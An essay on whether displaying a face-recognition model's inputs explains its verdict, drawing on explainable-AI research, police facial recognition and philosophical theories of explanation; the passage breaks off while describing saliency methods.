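# Does Showing a Model's Inputs Explain Its Output?

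## What is being shown, and what is supposed to be explained?

Research on explainable artificial intelligence tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. Many of the field's early systems worked from hand-written rules and showed users those rules in words. The literature review *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) reports that this was not enough. Most of today's systems learn from examples instead, and many are opaque models, which means people cannot follow the steps from input to output, even when they can see both. Designers can still provide an input display, which shows the user the data a model received for a decision but not how the model used it. People disagree about whether such a display explains the output or only lets the user judge whether the output is right.

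A face-matching system might receive two photographs, report "same person" and show the user both photographs. British police use a similar system. A government guide, *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), describes cameras that scan passers-by and software that compares each face with a watchlist of people the police are looking for. When the software finds a possible match, officers on the ground receive the camera still and the watchlist picture and decide whether they show the same person. The College of Policing's *Terminology* calls this human assessment "adjudication". A more general term is user validation, in which a person inspects the displayed data and judges whether the output is right.

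### From two photographs to a verdict

Before a face recognition model compares two photographs, software finds the face in each one and crops the picture around it. In *Vision Language Model Fusion for Explainable Face Recognition*, Estrada-Real, Alapatt and colleagues (2026) tested three specialised face recognition models on 200,000 pairs of photographs, using crops of 112 by 112 pixels aligned on five facial landmarks. A user who looks at the full photographs therefore sees more than the model received, and a coat or street sign that the user notices may not have been in the crop.

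A neural network then turns each crop into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the face. The networks in *Explaining Bias in Deep Face Recognition via Image Characteristics* (2022) produce 512 numbers per face. Training adjusts the network so that pictures of the same person get more similar lists than pictures of different people.

The next step measures how close the two lists are. The usual measure is cosine similarity, for which *Face Recognition* (2020) gives the standard formula:

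similarity(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

Here ‖a‖ is the length of the list when treated as an arrow, √(a₁² + a₂² + … + aₙ²). The similarity score lies between −1 and 1. Suppose each embedding had only two numbers, (3, 4) for the first photograph and (4, 3) for the second. The products add up to 12 + 12 = 24 and each arrow has length 5, so the score is 24/25, or 0.96. A third photograph with the embedding (4, −3) would score (12 − 12)/25 = 0 against the first. For real faces, Leroy, Mastropietro and colleagues (2025), in *Attributes Shape the Embedding Space of Face Recognition Models*, report average distances for one widely used model that correspond to a similarity of about 0.7 between pictures of the same person and about 0 between pictures of different people.

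In the last step, the system compares the score with a threshold fixed in advance. As *Towards A Comprehensive Visual Saliency Explanation Framework for AI-based Face Recognition Systems* (2024) describes it, the decision is "matching" if the score is above the threshold and "non-matching" otherwise. The choice of threshold sets the balance between false matches and missed matches. For AdaFace, one of the three models that Estrada-Real and colleagues tested, a threshold of 0.19 gives one false match in every thousand pairs of strangers, and a threshold of 0.23 gives one in ten thousand. The same two photographs, scoring 0.21, would therefore match at the first threshold but not at the second. The other two models need thresholds of 0.17 and 0.27 for the one-in-a-thousand rate. In British policing, the police choose the threshold. According to the government guide, a lower setting flags more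 possible matches but also wrongly flags more people, while a higher one misses more wanted people.

Anyone with a calculator can check these last two steps, but the embedding is harder to interpret. An engineer with access to the network could print every multiplication that led to the 512 numbers and still not know what the three-hundredth number records about a face. Leroy and colleagues say it is difficult to discern which properties the embeddings encode. Researchers do know some statistical patterns. Although the training labels in such systems concern only identity, the embeddings of men and women fall into separate regions. Leroy and colleagues also used pictures of 1,965 people, labelled for 40 attributes such as glasses or a smile, and found that for a large majority of the attributes, the distance between two people's embeddings depends on whether they share the attribute. *Beyond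 Identity* (2020) lists earlier work that recovered head pose, lighting and age from the same kind of data. Because these findings describe patterns across thousands of faces, a user cannot learn from them whether hair colour pushed one particular pair over the threshold.

### What a display can contain

An input display shows the data a model was given for one decision. Other kinds of display look similar, but arguments about one kind do not automatically apply to the others.

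A system may show stored examples it has retrieved for comparison, as when a doctor sees earlier patients who resemble the present one. *Explanation Ontology* (Chari, Seneviratne and colleagues, 2020) calls this a case-based explanation and distinguishes it from a trace-based one, which sets out the steps the system took. The watchlist photograph is a borderline case. The system retrieves it from a store but also uses it directly to compute the score, so it counts as an input to the decision.

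With a language model, a program that generates text, the designer usually gives the model source documents and shows them next to the answer. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, connects the recent term "justifiable AI" with chatbots that retrieve supporting evidence in this way. The documents are inputs, but the model also draws on what it learned in training, so they may be only part of the basis for the answer.

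That leaves the training data, the examples from which the model learned. The word "input" causes confusion here. *Questioning the AI* (Liao, Gruen and Miller, 2020) lists questions that users might ask about an AI system, and its "Input" category is about training data. *Information That Matters* (2024), a study of people affected by algorithmic decisions, uses a version of this list, and the same category includes questions about what data the system learns from and where it comes from. A company that promises to "show the inputs" could mean the two photographs or the collection of faces from which the network learned to compare them.

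### What a user may mean by "why?"

Liao and colleagues sorted their question bank into nine categories, then used it in interviews with 20 designers of AI products at IBM. "Why" is only one category, alongside "how", "why not", "what if" and others. For a match between two photographs, four questions cover most of what a user might ask, and "why did it say that?" might mean any of them.

The user may want to know whether the answer is right, for example whether two pictures show the same person. This is a question about the world, and the user can try to answer it by looking at the pictures.

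The user may instead want to know what data the system used. The photographs often answer that fully, but a photograph can contain several faces. Estrada-Real and colleagues also tested general models that handle both images and text, and some of these appear to have compared the wrong people in crowded pictures. A user who saw only the two photographs could not have noticed this.

Knowing what data a model received is different from knowing what in that data made the difference to its output. Plummer, Vasileva and colleagues (2019) studied the second question in *Why do These Match?*, for models that score how well two images go together. In their example, a ring and a necklace match because they have a similar colour. Marking the necklace as the important region is reasonable but tells the user nothing, since it is the only object in its picture. The important features also depend on the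 pair, so replacing one image can change which features of the other matter. To find these features, Plummer and colleagues hide parts of an image and measure how far the score falls, which can't be done just by looking at the pair.

Finally, "why?" can be a question about policy, that is, whether the system would decide other cases in the same way. Answering it takes evidence from many cases, and a pair of photographs is only one. When the National Physical Laboratory, a British testing body, examined the police's live system in 2023, it found an 89% chance that the software would correctly identify someone on the watchlist, and at worst a 1 in 6,000 chance that it would flag someone who was not on a list of 10,000. Error rates are a coarse answer, because they give the frequency of mistakes but not the rule behind them. A person who has just been stopped in the street also can't work them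 out, so *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026), a paper on how people can challenge algorithmic decisions, leaves the task of showing reliability to developers and authorities.

### Grounds for the answer and reports of the process

Two distinctions help keep these questions apart. The first is between justification and explanation. A justification gives grounds for believing that an output is correct, whatever produced it. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of social science research on explanation, makes the same distinction, saying that a justification tells people why a decision is good but need not describe how it was made. Suppose that both photographs show the same scar through the left eyebrow. The scar is a good ground for the verdict "same person", and would be just as good if a coin toss had produced that verdict. An explanation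 of the verdict would have to mention whatever raised the score above the threshold, which may or may not have been the scar.

Some writers ask more of a justification. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* holds that it includes grounds to believe that the decision is fair and rests on legitimate considerations. Pointing to a scar does not provide those grounds, and a correct match does not address the worry that the system relies on skin colour.

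The second pair is faithfulness and plausibility. Most later work follows the definitions in Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what actually produced the output. Plausibility is the degree to which it convinces people, faithful or not. *Foundation versus Domain-specific Models* (2025) provides a clear case of explanations that are plausible but not faithful, though that was not its aim. It used GPT-4o, a general model from OpenAI, to put into words the similarity judgments that AdaFace had made about pairs of faces. GPT-4o wrote sensibly about eyebrows, jawlines and the bridge of the nose, and in some cases corrected AdaFace's mistakes. But GPT-4o took no part in AdaFace's computation, and a text that corrects a judgment can hardly be a description of how that judgment was made.

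Nobody can tell whether an explanation is faithful just by reading it. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people who could judge this would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Researchers therefore use indirect tests, but these rest on different assumptions, and their conclusions can vary across tasks and models. For this reason, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still treats faithfulness as an open problem. Two photographs contain no claim about how the model reached its output, so they can be neither faithful nor unfaithful, and any account of the model's reasoning comes from the person looking at them.

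### Two opening positions

Those who count the display as an explanation start from the person who asks. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* holds that a text or picture becomes an explanation only through its effect on a particular person, with that person's knowledge, situation and goals. In *Four Principles of Explainable AI as Applied to Biometrics*, Phillips and Przybocki (2020) contrast a police officer in the middle of an incident, who needs very little explanation, with a convict preparing an appeal, who may want the most minute details of how the system found the match. Two photographs may be enough for the officer, and they would seem to satisfy the paper's first principle, which requires only "accompanying evidence or reason".

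Górski also argues that in credit scoring, technical accounts of how a model works often give rejected applicants nothing they can act on, and that a justification would serve them better. This support is only partial, because Górski means legal reasons, which someone has to spell out, and displaying data alone does not do that.

Written explanations, an alternative to showing the inputs, can also be unreliable. In *MLLM-based Textual Explanations for Face Comparison*, Sony, Jain and Ross (2026) ran a commercial face matcher on difficult images, including surveillance pictures. It rejected every pair showing different people and accepted 99.69% of pairs showing the same person, but its only output was a score. The language models they asked for written reasons often cited facial features that nobody could verify in the images, even when the verdict was correct. A user could sensibly prefer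 two photographs and a reliable matcher to those explanations.

On the opposing view, an explanation should describe the process that led to the output. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) says that the person asking wants to understand how the decision came about, not "to be persuaded that the decision is correct (even when it is)". Alongside their seemingly permissive first principle, Phillips and Przybocki have a principle of explanation accuracy, which requires an explanation to describe how the system reached its conclusion, whether the conclusion is right or wrong. If the system reports a false match, an officer who looks at the two photographs and sees two different people learns that the system made a mistake, but not how it made it. The display would have been the same if the system had reported "different people".

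On this view, the fact that users decide better with the photographs in front of them is also poor evidence that they have understood anything about the process. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words in a text whenever its output is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the good-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the system works.

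People do not reliably know how they themselves recognise faces. Phillips and Przybocki cite research in which people did not know which facial features matter for recognising someone. A user who agrees with the system's match and assumes that it relied on the eyes, as they think they did, may be wrong about both the system and themselves.

This disagreement is partly about what "explanation" means. One side thinks an explanation should give people what they need in order to act, and the other thinks it should describe what produced the output. Philosophers of science also disagree about what an explanation must contain.

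## Do theories of explanation allow the inputs alone to explain an output?

Philosophers built most of their theories of explanation around events such as eclipses, car crashes and spilled ink. When a face-matching program receives two photographs and reports "same person", that report is also an event with causes, so the theories apply to it too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* notes that these theories are about why things happen. Philosophers did not mean them to cover every use of the word "explain", such as explaining how to bake a pie or justifying a decision. Under these theories, a display would therefore not count as an explanation just because it helps users judge whether the verdict is right.

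### Conditions and a law

*Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948) illustrates its account with a thermometer. When the thermometer is plunged into hot water, the mercury drops briefly before it rises. The heat reaches the glass tube first, so the tube expands and leaves more room for the mercury. Then the mercury warms up and expands more than the glass. This explanation combines particular facts (a glass tube partly full of mercury, hot water) with general laws about how the two materials expand and how slowly glass conducts heat. Together, the facts and laws entail that the mercury will drop and then rise.

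This is the covering-law account, in which an explanation is an argument with the event as its conclusion. Hempel and Oppenheim set four requirements. The event must follow logically from the premises, the premises must include at least one general law that the argument needs, they must be testable, and they must be true. For the two photographs, the argument would look like this:

- Condition 1: The system received photographs x and y.
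- Condition 2: The threshold was 0.19.
- Law: For any two photographs, the system reports a match if similarity(f(x), f(y)) is above the threshold, where f is the function that turns a photograph into an embedding.
- Event: The system reported a match.

Showing the inputs supplies only the first condition. Nothing about the verdict follows from the inputs without f, which in a trained network consists of millions of numbers.

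Objecting that f is not a law does not help the display's defenders. Philosophers usually separate laws from generalisations that just happen to be true. The encyclopedia gives Hempel's example of a school board whose members are all bald, which does not explain why any one of them is bald. The function f is closer to a law than that, since it also determines what the system would report for pairs that nobody has tried. But it describes a single product and changes whenever the company retrains the network. If f is therefore not a law, the covering-law account provides no explanation of the verdict, with or without the display.

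They might try a narrower law: "Whenever this system receives exactly these two photographs, it reports a match." If the software always gives the same output for the same input, this is true, and a user who has seen the photographs and the verdict already knows it. Hempel, in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation and Other Essays in the Philosophy of Science*, rejects a similar attempt to explain Hitler's decision to invade Russia by saying that anyone exactly like Hitler, in exactly the same circumstances, decides to invade Russia. This only repeats that Hitler decided to invade. The law about the photographs is slightly less empty, because a user can run the same two files again, but it has no consequences for any other pair.

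Hempel and Oppenheim also hold that a full explanation could have been used to predict the event beforehand. Suppose the display hides the verdict, and a user has to guess it from the photographs. Many users would guess correctly, but they would do so by recognising the face themselves and assuming that the system is usually right. This reasoning fits a looser model that Hempel added later, in which a statistical law makes the event highly probable. For example, a patient recovers from a streptococcus infection because they took penicillin and most people who take it recover. Under this model, the system reported a match because the photographs show the same person and it reports a match for nearly all such pairs.

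This is the best result for the display under the covering-law account, but the law comes from accuracy tests, not from the photographs. The account also fails for mistakes. The threshold keeps false matches rare, so the statistical law makes a false match improbable and therefore does not explain it.

Users who look at two photographs often point to a likeness, such as the same jaw. The nineteenth-century logician W. S. Jevons thought that explaining consists in pointing out resemblances. On this view, showing that shooting stars are pieces of a comet explains them. Hempel and Oppenheim reply that this helps only people who already assume that friction produces heat and light. The shared jaw would likewise explain the verdict only together with a generalisation about how jaws affect the score.

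### Leaving out the obvious

Everyday explanations rarely mention laws. If someone says a lump of butter melted because it was put in a hot frying pan, the explanation is elliptical, meaning it leaves out what everyone in the conversation takes for granted. Hempel considers this kind of incompleteness harmless.

The display could perhaps be an elliptical explanation for an engineer who has the network's files. The missing law is on the engineer's computer, and running the program amounts to deriving the verdict from it. Two photographs plus a printout of every number in the network would then be a complete explanation that no human could follow. Hempel could accept this odd consequence, because he compares explanations to mathematical proofs, which are valid or invalid whether or not a particular reader understands them.

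Most users don't have the files and couldn't state the law even roughly, so the display isn't just omitting something they take for granted. Hempel has weaker categories for such cases. A partial explanation accounts for an event only in general terms, as when Freud explained a wrong date in his notes by an unconscious wish. The wish might explain why he made some slip that expressed it, but not why he made that particular one. An explanation sketch gives an outline that further research could fill in. Two photographs alone hardly provide an outline, but they become part of a reasonable sketch if the user also learns that the system crops each face, computes two embeddings and compares their similarity with a threshold.

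Sometimes a display of the inputs is enough to explain the output. Hempel retells a newspaper story about a man whose house got cold whenever he watched television in winter. The television stood under the thermostat and warmed it, which switched off the heating. Once the man heard this, he needed no further explanation. Similarly, suppose a clerk attaches the wrong photograph to a watchlist entry, and an officer wonders why the system failed to recognise a man it had recognised the day before. The officer opens the display, sees a stranger's face and understands why. In both cases, the person was missing a surprising fact about the starting conditions and could work out the rest.

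Hempel also warns that people without the background knowledge may be satisfied with the same explanation. Whether somebody accepts an explanation depends on the person and does not determine whether the explanation is logically adequate.

### The ink bottle

Michael Scriven, one of Hempel's main critics in the 1950s and 1960s, thought that ordinary explanations were complete without any law. In his best-known example, a man reaching for a dictionary catches the table with his knee and knocks over an ink bottle, which ruins the carpet. The man can explain the damage by saying that he knocked over the ink. Scriven held that this explanation is complete and that a caveman could have given it with equal certainty, although neither could state a true general law about knees, tables and ink.

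Salmon's history of these debates, *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation*, gives another example. Someone explains that a car radiator burst because the car was left outside without antifreeze on a night when the temperature fell to 10°F. If a listener doubts this, the speaker can add that water expands when it freezes. In Scriven's view, this law supports an explanation that was already complete, while in Hempel's view it supplies a missing part.

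Theories of explanation provide the strongest argument that displaying the inputs can explain the output. If "I knocked over the ink" explains a stain by naming only the event that triggered it, then "the system received these two photographs" might explain the system's verdict.

Hempel answered that the word "because" implies an unstated generalisation. Without one, the man has only said that a knock came before a stain. The cave-man's certainty also depends on what he assumes. If he thinks that any opaque liquid stains any cloth, he will be wrong about mercury on a rug and ink on stain-resistant fabric. *Explanations and their Justifications* (1961), a reply to Scriven in *Philosophy of Science*, argued that even if an explanation can be separated from its supporting grounds, this is no objection to Hempel's account.

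Listeners rely on the generalisation whether or not it is part of the explanation. They have been knocking things over since childhood, so they know that a cork in the bottle would have saved the carpet and that a light touch on a heavy table would have done nothing. They can use this knowledge even though they cannot write it down as a law.

Most users of a face matcher know something closer to "it reports a match when two people look alike to me". This is largely a generalisation about the user's perception. It works as long as the user and the system agree, but people mostly ask for an explanation when they disagree. It also omits the threshold, and changing the threshold can change the verdict for the same photographs.

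The cases also differ in how much the answer tells the listener. A cat or a curtain moving in the wind could have spilled the ink, so the man's answer rules out real alternatives. An officer who reads "same person" on a screen already knows that the system compared two photographs of faces, so naming the photographs as the cause adds very little, except in cases like the clerk's mistake.

Scriven's further reply is harder to dismiss. He thought that identifying causes is a learned skill, that some people are better at it than others, and that their skill can be tested. An operator who had reviewed thousands of matches from a particular matcher, and found out each time whether it was right, might develop this skill for that matcher. Two photographs might be enough for this operator, just as a strange noise from an engine is enough for an experienced mechanic. But the operator would have learned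 the skill from thousands of other cases, and a newcomer who sees the same display does not have it.

### Some information about the causes

The philosopher David Lewis requires much less of an explanation. His main thesis in *Causal Explanation* (1986) is that "to explain an event is to provide some information about its causal history". The causes of a car crash may include an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver and a blind corner, each of which has causes of its own. Nobody could list them all, so every real explanation gives only some of them.

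Lewis uses an old example of an empty explanation to show how little an explanation needs to include. A doctor says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", a power to cause sleep. Lewis argues that this still tells us something, because it rules out the possibility that opium does nothing and the merchants who sell it secretly give each patient a real sleeping drug.

The two photographs meet this standard. A user who sees them can rule out that the system compared pictures of two other people. If the display shows every input, the user can also rule out that the system used a name or an address.

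However, the user learns less from them than it seems. Lewis counts something as a cause if the event would not have happened without it, and without any photographs there would have been no verdict. So the arrival of the photographs was a cause, but the faces in them may not have been. A broken system that reported "same person" for every pair would produce the same display. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related problem that Wesley Salmon raised for the covering-law account. John Jones regularly takes birth control pills, no man who does so becomes pregnant, and therefore Jones does not become pregnant. The argument is valid, but the pills had nothing to do with his not becoming pregnant. Similarly, a street sign outside the crop had nothing to do with the verdict.

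Lewis also lists ways in which explanations can be unsatisfactory, and several apply to the display. It leaves open many very different causal histories. The user already knows most of what it contains, and it may not concern the part of the history that interests them. It also does not correct false beliefs they already held, for example that the system relied mainly on the eyes. The full printout of the network would have a different fault on Lewis's list, because it contains more than anyone could take in.

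Lewis did not think it worth arguing over whether a very poor explanation still counts as an explanation. Someone who wants to call a display of the inputs an explanation can therefore cite Lewis, but only to call it a very poor one.

### Why a match rather than no match?

People who ask why something happened often have an alternative in mind. Lewis gives the example of asking why he went to Melbourne in 1979 rather than to Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington. He went because Monash University, in Melbourne, had invited him. It would have been wrong to answer that he likes places with good friends, good philosophy and plenty of trains. That liking was one of the causes of the trip, but it would equally have been a cause if he had gone to one of the other places.

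The display has the same defect as the remark about trains. It does not explain why the system reported a match rather than no match, because the two photographs would have been among the causes of either result.

Peter Lipton, who developed this idea in the 1990s, proposed that an answer to such a question must cite a cause of what happened that has no counterpart in the case where it didn't happen. In a standard example, Jones has paresis, a late complication of syphilis, and Smith does not. Jones's syphilis explains why Jones rather than Smith has paresis, provided Smith never had syphilis. The explanation works even though it would fail Hempel's test of high probability, since most people with syphilis never develop paresis.

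One could apply Lipton's condition to the face matcher by showing a second pair of photographs, which the system rejected, next to the first. That would be an improvement, but the two pairs would differ in thousands of ways, including lighting, pose, age and hair. The user still wouldn't know which differences affected the score.

In *The Scientific Image* (1980), Bas van Fraassen gives a pragmatic account of explanation, in which an explanation is an answer to a why-question. The questioner's context determines both which alternatives are being contrasted with the actual outcome and what counts as a relevant answer. For some alternatives, a display of the inputs answers the question well. Suppose a police officer asks why the system flagged this man rather than his brother, who is also on the watchlist but was standing out of the camera's view. The display shows that the system received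 a picture of the man but not of his brother.

Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected in 1987 that van Fraassen had put no limits on what a context could make relevant, so almost anything could explain almost anything. Even without such limits, the person who builds the display does not get to choose the question under van Fraassen's account. A driver whom the police stop because of a match usually wants to know why it was a match, and the photographs alone do not answer that question.

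### What would have happened otherwise

James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) makes this concern with alternatives a general requirement. An explanation must let people answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different, especially how the outcome would have changed if someone had intervened on one of its causes. The relationship between cause and outcome needs to hold only across some range of changes, not as a strict law. The ink bottle explanation therefore meets the requirement, because there would have been no stain without the knock.

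The display fails this requirement, as a simplified example shows. Suppose two matchers score a pair of photographs by taking a weighted average of how similar the eyes are and how similar the hair is. Matcher A puts 90% of the weight on the eyes, and matcher B puts 90% on the hair. The eyes and the hair each have a similarity of 0.30, so both matchers give a score of 0.30, which is above the match threshold of 0.19. If one person then puts on a hat and the hair similarity drops to zero, matcher A's score falls to 0.27, which is still a match, but matcher B's falls to 0.03, which is not.

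The two matchers would have had the same display and the same verdict for the original pair. A single input and output cannot distinguish between them, so one has to change the photographs and run the system again.

A user of an accurate system can answer one of Woodward's what-if questions. If the second photograph had shown a stranger, the system would probably have reported no match. This explanation is shallow because it covers only one coarse change. It also requires the user to know how accurate the system is. Like the statistical law, it cannot explain a false match, where the second photograph did show a stranger.

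### The steps in between

Salmon came to believe that neither laws nor statistics were enough and that an explanation must trace the physical processes leading to an event. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his test for a causal process was whether it could carry a mark. A scuff on a baseball travels with the ball, so the moving ball is a causal process. A moving shadow is not, because a change to its shape at one place does not persist as it moves on. Explaining why two billiard balls collided means tracing each ball's path to the point where they met.

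In *Thinking about Mechanisms* (2000), which takes its examples from biology, Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver describe a mechanism as parts and their activities, organised so that they regularly lead from starting conditions to an end state. On this account, a biologist explains how a signal passes between two nerve cells by describing what happens at each stage, and reporting only that one cell fired and then the other did explains nothing. An input display shown with its verdict likewise gives the starting conditions and the end state but leaves out the mechanism.

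Adding the general sequence of cropping, embedding, scoring and thresholding would help. Machamer, Darden and Craver accept that descriptions stop at whatever parts a field treats as basic, so the description doesn't have to include every multiplication. But the sequence is the same for every pair of photographs, and nobody can describe in detail how the embedding step distinguishes one face from another.

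Rabiza, in a paper that applies the mechanistic approach to deep learning, says that a better description would identify the neurons, layers, circuits or patterns of activity that matter and what each of them does. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that much current research divides the problem into pieces and so fails to show how a trained system works as a whole. They think that people need this wider understanding for purposes such as safety. If they are right, even a good account of why two particular photographs matched would not provide the understanding people need.

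### How much does opacity matter?

Some philosophers of machine learning think people worry too much about opaque models. Their arguments are mostly about other questions, so they give only limited support to the idea that displaying the inputs can explain an output when users cannot see the steps.

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan argues that scientists can use an opaque model to understand something in the world. One of her examples is a simulation by the economist Thomas Schelling. Two kinds of actor live on a grid and move whenever fewer than 30% of their neighbours are of their own kind. The grid ends up segregated, although no actor wants that. Someone who doesn't know how the simulation was coded can still learn from it how segregation might arise, and Schelling himself used coins on a checkerboard. Sullivan argues that understanding is limited by "link uncertainty",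 a lack of evidence that the model corresponds to what happens in real neighbourhoods.

Sullivan's claim is about using a model to understand something else, such as segregation or disease, whereas a person who asks why a face matcher reported a match wants to understand the model itself. Sullivan distinguishes the two and agrees that hidden workings can prevent people from understanding how a model works. In the extreme case where people know only the inputs and outputs, she says the possibility of explanation seems "quite limited". A user who is shown the inputs is close to that position.

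A defender of the display could use one exception in her paper. Suppose a machine computes factorials, so that 4 gives 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24, and its workings are hidden. Someone who knows what a factorial is can see a 4 go in and a 24 come out and understand the result well enough, whatever method the machine uses, while someone who doesn't know learns little. Users of a face matcher know what it means for two photographs to show the same person, so perhaps they also understand its verdict well enough.

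The comparison fails because the factorial machine computes factorials, while a face matcher computes a similarity score that usually, but not always, agrees with whether the photographs show the same person. A user who knows what "same person" means has a standard for judging the verdict, but still doesn't know what the system computed.

In a later paper, *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* (2022), Sullivan argues that when a mistake would do more harm, people should demand both better evidence that the model is right and more transparency about how it works. By that standard, two photographs would be less adequate when the model's output is used to make an arrest than when it is used to sort holiday pictures.

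Replies to Sullivan have continued. In *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty* (2026), Jensen questions Sullivan's comparison of machine learning models with simple models like Schelling's. Jensen instead treats machine learning models as phenomenological models, which capture a pattern in the data without describing what produces it. In *Digging deeper with deep learning?* (2025), Beisbart examines when deep neural networks can give people explanatory understanding of the world. Both papers are mainly about what scientists can learn with the models, so they give little support to the idea that a user understands a verdict after seeing its inputs.

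Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) consider the outputs of neural networks in *What is Interpretability?* and conclude that the networks are explainable. According to Prasetya's summary in *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*, they examine four accounts of explanation, including Hempel's two models and the mechanistic ones, and find that none rules out an explanation for being complex, since a derivation with ten million steps is still a derivation. Prasetya replies that they left out the unificationist account, on which good explanations derive many different facts from a few patterns of argument, and that complexity does count against an explanation on this account.

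Even if Erasmus and colleagues are right that the verdict has an explanation, that explanation includes the network's function or mechanism, and the two photographs are only its first part. Their argument therefore counts against the claim that nobody can explain a neural network, but it doesn't support the claim that showing the inputs alone explains the output.

Andrés Páez takes a more user-centred approach in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He argues that explanations should help particular people understand a model, and that they can do so without being strictly true of every detail. He concludes that people need an approximate model, a simpler one that behaves roughly like the original and that they can reason with. For a face matcher, this might be a short list of rules that predicts most of its verdicts. Two photographs contain no such rules, so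 displaying them can be inadequate on a pragmatic approach too.

The table applies each account to a case in which a user sees two photographs and the verdict "same person" and wants to know why the system reported a match.

| Account | What an explanation needs | Verdict on the bare display |
|---|---|---|
| Covering-law | Conditions plus a law that entails the output or makes it highly probable | Fails: the law is missing |
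| Scriven's | A cause that the listener can recognise as one, with no law stated | Fails for most users, but might pass for an operator with long experience of the system |
| Causal-history | Some true information about the causes | Passes, barely |
| Contrastive | A difference between this case and one with the other verdict | Fails |
| Pragmatic | A relevant answer to the question that the person is asking | Fails for "why a match?", but passes for some other questions |
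| Interventionist | How the output would change if the input changed | Fails |
| Mechanistic | The parts and activities that lead from input to output | Fails: only the two ends are visible |

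## What do the inputs leave open about how the model decided, and what would settle it?

Different models can produce the same display, as the two matchers that relied on eyes and hair showed. Another invented example shows that many models can fit one pair of photographs, and what it takes to tell them apart.

Suppose a system gives every pair of photographs two numbers between 0 and 1, one for how similar the faces are and one for how similar the backgrounds are. Its score is a weighted sum of the two:

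score = w × face similarity + (1 − w) × background similarity

The system reports a match if the score is above 0.75. Two photographs of a woman at her desk have a face similarity of 0.90 and a background similarity of 0.90. Model A uses only the face (w = 1) and model B uses only the background (w = 0). Both models score 0.90 and report a match, so their users see the same photographs and the same result.

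Showing the score as well would not help, because the formula gives 0.90 for this pair whatever the value of w. The photographs, the score and the verdict therefore fit infinitely many models. An intervention, which changes one part of the input to see whether the output changes, can tell these models apart. For example, replacing the office in one photograph with a beach, while leaving the face alone, might lower the background similarity to 0.10. Model A would still score 0.90 and report a match, but model B would score 0.10 and would not. Any other model of this form would score 0.10 + 0.80w, so a score of 0.50 would mean that w is 0.5.

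One intervention is enough here only because w is the only unknown. A model C that takes the lower of the two similarities would also score 0.90 on the original pair and 0.10 after the change of background, like model B. To tell B and C apart, someone has to restore the office background and change the face instead. If the face similarity is then 0.10, B still scores 0.90 and C scores 0.10. Some systems have a known decision rule, which makes these tests unnecessary. But nobody can write down a short formula for a face recognition network, so researchers have to guess which changes are worth trying.

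### Shortcuts in real models

Model B uses a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not what the task is about. Real models do this too. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) repeated a well-known experiment in which a network learned to recognise horses from a standard collection of photographs. For one picture of a horse, the analysis traced the answer partly to a watermark in the bottom left corner. Someone who saw only the picture and the answer "horse" would have had no reason to suspect this. Researchers call relying on such a shortcut a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its master's reactions.

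More recently, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, studied models that compare images. They used BiLRP, a technique that traces a similarity score back through the network to pairs of regions, one in each image. When comparing two photographs of garbage trucks, CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with text, relied partly on a written logo in the lower left corner of both pictures. Two other models, SimCLR and BarlowTwins, relied on the trucks themselves. This is close to a real version of models A and B, since the models rated the same pair of images as similar for different reasons.

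BiLRP only estimates what mattered, so Kauffmann and colleagues also tested the logo's effect by inserting it into every truck picture, which made it useless for telling one type of truck from another. CLIP's accuracy at sorting the trucks into eight types fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. The logo had therefore made a difference, although CLIP still sorted most of the pictures correctly when the logo was uninformative.

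They found a more worrying case in PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP for medical images. It gave similar embeddings to chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients because the scans had similar text printed on them. A classifier built on these embeddings reached 88.6% accuracy on test scans from two sources, with the COVID-19 and non-COVID-19 classes weighted equally. But in the source that contained the COVID-19 scans, it wrongly labeled 40% of the scans from patients without the disease as COVID-19.

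Some shortcuts are invisible, unlike the logo or the printed text, which an attentive user might have suspected. Kauffmann and colleagues also studied a simple inspection model that compares a photograph of a product with photographs of flawless ones. The model relied partly on very fine pixel patterns, including some in the background. When the researchers switched to a better method of shrinking the photographs, which smooths out these patterns, the share of defective products the model missed rose from 4% to 26%. Nobody could have predicted this by looking at the photographs, whose quality had improved.

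### Hiding parts of the picture

Designers can display more than the pair itself. The most common addition is a saliency map, an overlay marking the parts of an input estimated to have influenced the output most. Plummer and colleagues make such a map by hiding parts of the picture and measuring how the score changes, which amounts to running hundreds of small interventions.

RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation) is a popular method of this kind. It covers random parts of an image, runs the model, and repeats this many times with different masks. It averages the masks, giving more weight to those that left the model's answer with a high probability. It rates pixels as important if they were usually visible when that probability was high.

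RISE was designed for models that put one image into a category, so Lu, Xu and Ebrahimi adapted it to pairs of faces in *Towards Visual Saliency Explanations of Face Verification*. Their method, CorrRISE, makes 500 random masks, each with ten square patches. It applies each mask to one photograph, leaves the other unchanged and computes the new similarity score. Each pixel's value on the map is the correlation, across all 500 rounds, between the score and how visible that pixel was. The map marks a pixel as similar to the other face if the score tends to be higher when the pixel is visible, and as dissimilar if the score tends to be lower. CorrRISE then repeats the process for the other photograph.

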